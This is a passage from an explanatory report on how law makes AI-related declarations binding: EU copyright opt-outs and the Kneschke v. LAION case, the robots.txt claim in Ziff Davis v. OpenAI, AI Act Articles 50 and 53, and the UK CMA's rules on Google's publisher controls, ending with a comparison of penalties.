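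Young and colleagues also accept that viewers may grow suspicious of files without credentials, and cite WITNESS on the divide this could create. They suggest that checkers might eventually need to display a result such as "provenance cannot be asserted", and that people should then use other evidence to help them judge the recording. Such a result would be fairer than a warning, though viewers might still read it as one.

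Watermarks make the privacy problem harder. A bystander can delete the credential from a video before posting it, but if the camera also added a watermark linked to a stored copy of the credential, anyone with access to the detector and the database can recover the credential. The database's operator could delete the copy at the bystander's request, unless a government had already demanded it.

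## Laws that require declarations or give them force

Nearly every declaration described so far is voluntary. Nobody has to publish an agent card, and the companies that plan to honour the shared training token could change their minds. A law can require a company to publish a declaration, require it to honour someone else's, or penalise it for a false one. Most laws do only some of this. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires AI companies to mark the pictures their systems generate, but it doesn't require social platforms to keep the marks.

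### Reserving copyright in the EU

Training a model involves copying the training material, and copying a protected work needs permission unless an exception applies. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the use of software to analyse large amounts of digital material. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose, even for profit. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means" for online content. EU courts have so far consistently treated AI training as a form of mining, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*.

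A valid reservation is therefore a preference declaration with legal effect. An AI company may copy articles from the Gazette, the invented newspaper, for training unless the Gazette reserves its rights, in which case the company needs a licence or some other legal basis. Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations, and rightsholders can't opt out of it.

The directive doesn't name a file format, so courts have had to decide what counts as machine-readable.

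### Kneschke v. LAION

The main case concerns LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B dataset of image links. In 2021 it downloaded a picture by photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency to check whether the picture matched its description. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading and scraping, as Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* notes, but in ordinary English. Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg.

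In 2024 the Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception and suggested that the agency's sentences were probably a valid reservation, since modern software can interpret ordinary language. On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal but disagreed on this point. It held that a reservation in natural language was not machine-readable in 2021, so LAION could rely on the general mining exception as well as the research one, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

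The appeal court's test was whether software could detect the reservation and act on it automatically. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* argues that this is impossible at scale without a shared vocabulary, which the IETF's AIPREF group is trying to write. LAION had similarly argued that software must be able to find a restriction, understand it and classify it correctly. A sentence that forbids "scraping" is fairly hard to classify because it doesn't specify what the scraper may do with the copies.

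The date in the ruling matters because a language model can now read an agency's terms in seconds. A court considering a download from 2026 might therefore accept a sentence that was inadequate for one from 2021. A publisher couldn't safely rely on that, though, since a developer could argue that even the Gazette's faulty header, "train-ai=no", was not actionable, although any person would understand it.

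The court was less strict about who can make a reservation. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* explains that the agency's opt-out could in principle have protected Kneschke, although he hadn't written it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the lower court had taken the same view, even though the agency held only a non-exclusive licence. A freelance photographer whose picture appears on the Gazette's site may therefore benefit from the newspaper's robots.txt file.

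heise online's *AI Training* describes how the court divided the work of proof. The rightsholder has to make the reservation in machine-readable form, and whoever copies the work has to prove that they complied with it. A publisher would do well to keep dated copies of its robots.txt file, because the dispute may arise years after the download.

The ruling isn't final. Freshfields notes that the court allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

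No regulator enforces Article 4(3) itself. A rightsholder has to sue in a national court, show that the defendant copied the work, and ask for damages or an order to stop. Kneschke could easily show copying because LAION had published its dataset. The Gazette would find it much harder to show copying by a company that keeps its training data private.

### Robots.txt in a US court

US copyright law has no equivalent of Article 4(3), so when the publisher Ziff Davis, whose titles then included Mashable, PCMag and IGN, sued OpenAI in 2025, it invoked section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That section forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had violated it by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. Under the statute, such a measure must require some information, process or treatment,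 such as a password, to be used with the owner's authority to gain access.

In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't physically stop anyone from walking on the lawn. The robots.txt standard also describes its rules as requests that don't prevent access. The claim had been worth bringing because the statute allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and a crawler may fetch millions of pages.

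The ruling didn't decide Ziff Davis's main claim, copyright infringement, and a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. But this ruling suggests that a US publisher who wants section 1201's protection needs a real barrier, such as a login or perhaps a network block like Cloudflare's. In the EU, the same robots.txt line could make the copying unlawful even though it blocks nothing.

### Article 53 of the AI Act

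Article 53 of the AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Each company must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting Article 4(3) reservations. The Act's preamble says this should apply wherever the training took place. Each company must also publish a declaration of its own, summarising the content used to train its model. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements, but not from these two duties.

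The duties began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and, for scraped content, the top 10% of web domains by volume. The Gazette can look for its own domain there, but a missing domain shows only that the newspaper wasn't among the largest sources.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. In its copyright chapter, signatories promise that their training crawlers will follow robots.txt. They also promise to honour other machine-readable signals that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable and widely used by rightsholders. Spawning's ai.txt would have trouble meeting either condition. The chapter also bars signatories from bypassing paywalls and requires them to provide a contact point for complaints.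 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these companies on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information, and evaluate a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary. This gives it far more information than a publisher can get from a server log. However, according to the preamble, the AI Office should not check training data work by work. It can examine whether a company has a sound policy and follows it, but the Gazette would still have to go to court over a particular article.

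### Marks on AI output

Article 50 of the AI Act requires factual declarations. Companies that supply systems for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable format. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Tools that only assist with standard editing, or don't substantially change what the user put in, are exempt. Separately, people and companies that publish deepfakes must disclose them to viewers.

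Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A deal that the European Parliament and the Council reached in May gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

A second voluntary code covers marking AI-generated content. Under its March 2026 draft, companies would use both signed metadata, which a C2PA content credential could provide, and an invisible watermark. Using both makes sense because platforms often strip metadata. Under the drafts, companies would also give the public a free way to detect their marks. In August, most of the companies that Indicator and WITNESS checked still seemed not to offer one.

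National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce most of these rules. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The national authorities can demand technical documents, buy products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An inspector can also generate a few hundred images and look for the marks, which is much easier than finding out what a model was trained on. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a test like this in September and found signals in most of the files. The test was too small to show how well the industry complies, and many of the tools were still in their grace period.

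Open-source generators have to mark their output too, but anyone who runs one on their own computer may be able to delete the line of code that adds the watermark. Article 50 doesn't penalise a user for removing a mark, or a platform for losing one. As passed in 2025, a California law forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, starting in January 2027.

### The UK's requirement on Google

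Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than the EU in specifying how Google must treat a refusal. In October 2025 it found that Google, which handles more than 90% of UK searches (PPC Land, 2026), had "strategic market status" in general search. That finding allowed the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct, and it imposed the first on 3 June 2026.

The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* requires Google to give publishers "effective controls" over content that its search crawlers collect. Publishers must be able to withhold that content from training and from grounding (use in live answers). The requirement covers AI features in Google Search, such as AI Overviews, and separate products such as Gemini. It applies to answers shown to people in the UK.

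Google has to offer this through two controls. One is Google-Extended, the robots.txt token. The other is a setting in Search Console, Google's free service for site owners. The CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes* and the help page Google's *Search generative AI control* assign them as follows:

| | To refuse training | To refuse grounding |
|---|---|---|
| AI features in Google Search | Google-Extended | Search Console setting |
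| Gemini and other Google AI products | Google-Extended | Google-Extended |

Publishers had asked for separate controls for training and grounding everywhere. Google objected that publishers could then take the traffic that grounding brings while refusing the training that makes the product possible. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), left Google-Extended as a single control because the regulator had seen no evidence that its concerns required a split.

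Only Google and the site's owner can read the Search Console setting because, unlike a robots.txt rule, it isn't in a public file. Sites are included by default. An owner can exclude a whole domain or one branch of it, such as gazette.example/archive/, and the choice applies to everything below it. Google says the change usually takes a few days.

Most of the requirement, including folder-level control, took effect on 3 December 2026. Page-level control follows on 3 March 2027. Google had argued that page-level control would mean constantly re-crawling the web, while two publishers said that a simple page tag would be enough. The CMA saw no evidence that extra crawling was needed but accepted that Google needed nine months to introduce page-level control.

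The requirement also covers several ways in which Google could honour a refusal in form only:

- Google may not penalise a site for opting out, for example by ranking it lower in ordinary results or removing its snippets. The CMA accepts that there may be indirect effects on ranking that Google can't control.
- Google may not get the content elsewhere to evade a refusal, for instance by knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. It may still use open-source datasets that obtained the content legally.
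- Google has to extend the controls to new AI products as it develops them.

The exception for open datasets is large. Many publishers told the CMA that it would let Google ignore their refusals, and that the legality of some of these datasets is in dispute. The CMA replied, correctly, that open datasets are available to anyone, but this doesn't help a publisher whose pages are in one. Google also doesn't have to remove content it added to its search models before the publisher opted out.

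### Click data and the decision to opt out

Under the requirement, Google must report how often a site's content appears in its AI features and how often people click through, because publishers need to know how many readers AI Overviews bring before they can sensibly decide whether to leave. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported in November that some publishers wanted these figures before they tried the control.

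Google began adding click data for sites worldwide on 1 December, two days before the deadline. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, quotes Google's claim that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI search features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, found that most of the sites he checked did not, though he warns that they aren't a fair sample.

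Both findings could be right, but neither is enough to decide whether a site should opt out. As Wilson-Beales points out, the clicks show how much traffic a site could lose, but some of those readers might arrive through ordinary results instead. The figures also can't show how many people read the AI answer and never visited any site.

### What Google has to show the CMA

The CMA can ask for evidence from inside Google, while a publisher has only its own server logs. The *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires a report by 3 January 2027, another in July and one a year after that. Google has to explain how each control works, how it tested the control (the notice suggests deliberate attempts to make it fail, known as adversarial testing), and what it did to avoid getting content that publishers had refused it from other sources. It also has to state how many publishers used each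 control and give the methods and results of any audits.

A named officer at Google must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to make sure the report is complete and accurate. This is another factual declaration by an interested party, but the CMA, which receives the report, can investigate it. The 2024 Act behind the requirement lets the CMA demand more information, order Google to run a particular test, and have an outside expert report on the company. Publishers will see less than the CMA, which expects to make Google publish a summary or a version without confidential material.

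The requirement doesn't make Google pay for content. In a letter to Parliament, the CMA said it may add measures on payment if publishers still can't get fair value.

### Penalties for ignoring a duty and for false statements

The maximum penalties differ a good deal. Where the table gives a percentage and a sum, the higher one applies to large companies.

| Law | Who enforces it | Breaking the duty | Misleading the enforcer |
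|---|---|---|---|
| EU copyright directive, Article 4 | Rightsholders, in national courts | Damages or an order to stop | Depends on national court rules |
| AI Act, Article 53 | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
| AI Act, Article 50 | National authorities and the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |
| UK requirement on Google | CMA | 10% of worldwide turnover | 1%, and possible prosecution |

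Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum British fine would be over $40 billion. An actual fine would probably be far smaller. Publishers harmed by a breach can also sue Google under the UK Act, even if the CMA decides not to take action.

The last column covers lies told to a regulator or a court. The laws cover lies told to the public less well. A company that published a false training summary would break Article 53, but a website that reserved rights it didn't own would face no penalty under the copyright directive, and its reservation would have no effect. If Fenwick Labs reported a score of 0.87 on its model card after measuring 0.61, none of the four laws would apply, because a translation model isn't general-purpose and the score isn't a mark on its output. A customer would have to rely on its contract with Fenwick or on the general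 law against misleading advertising.
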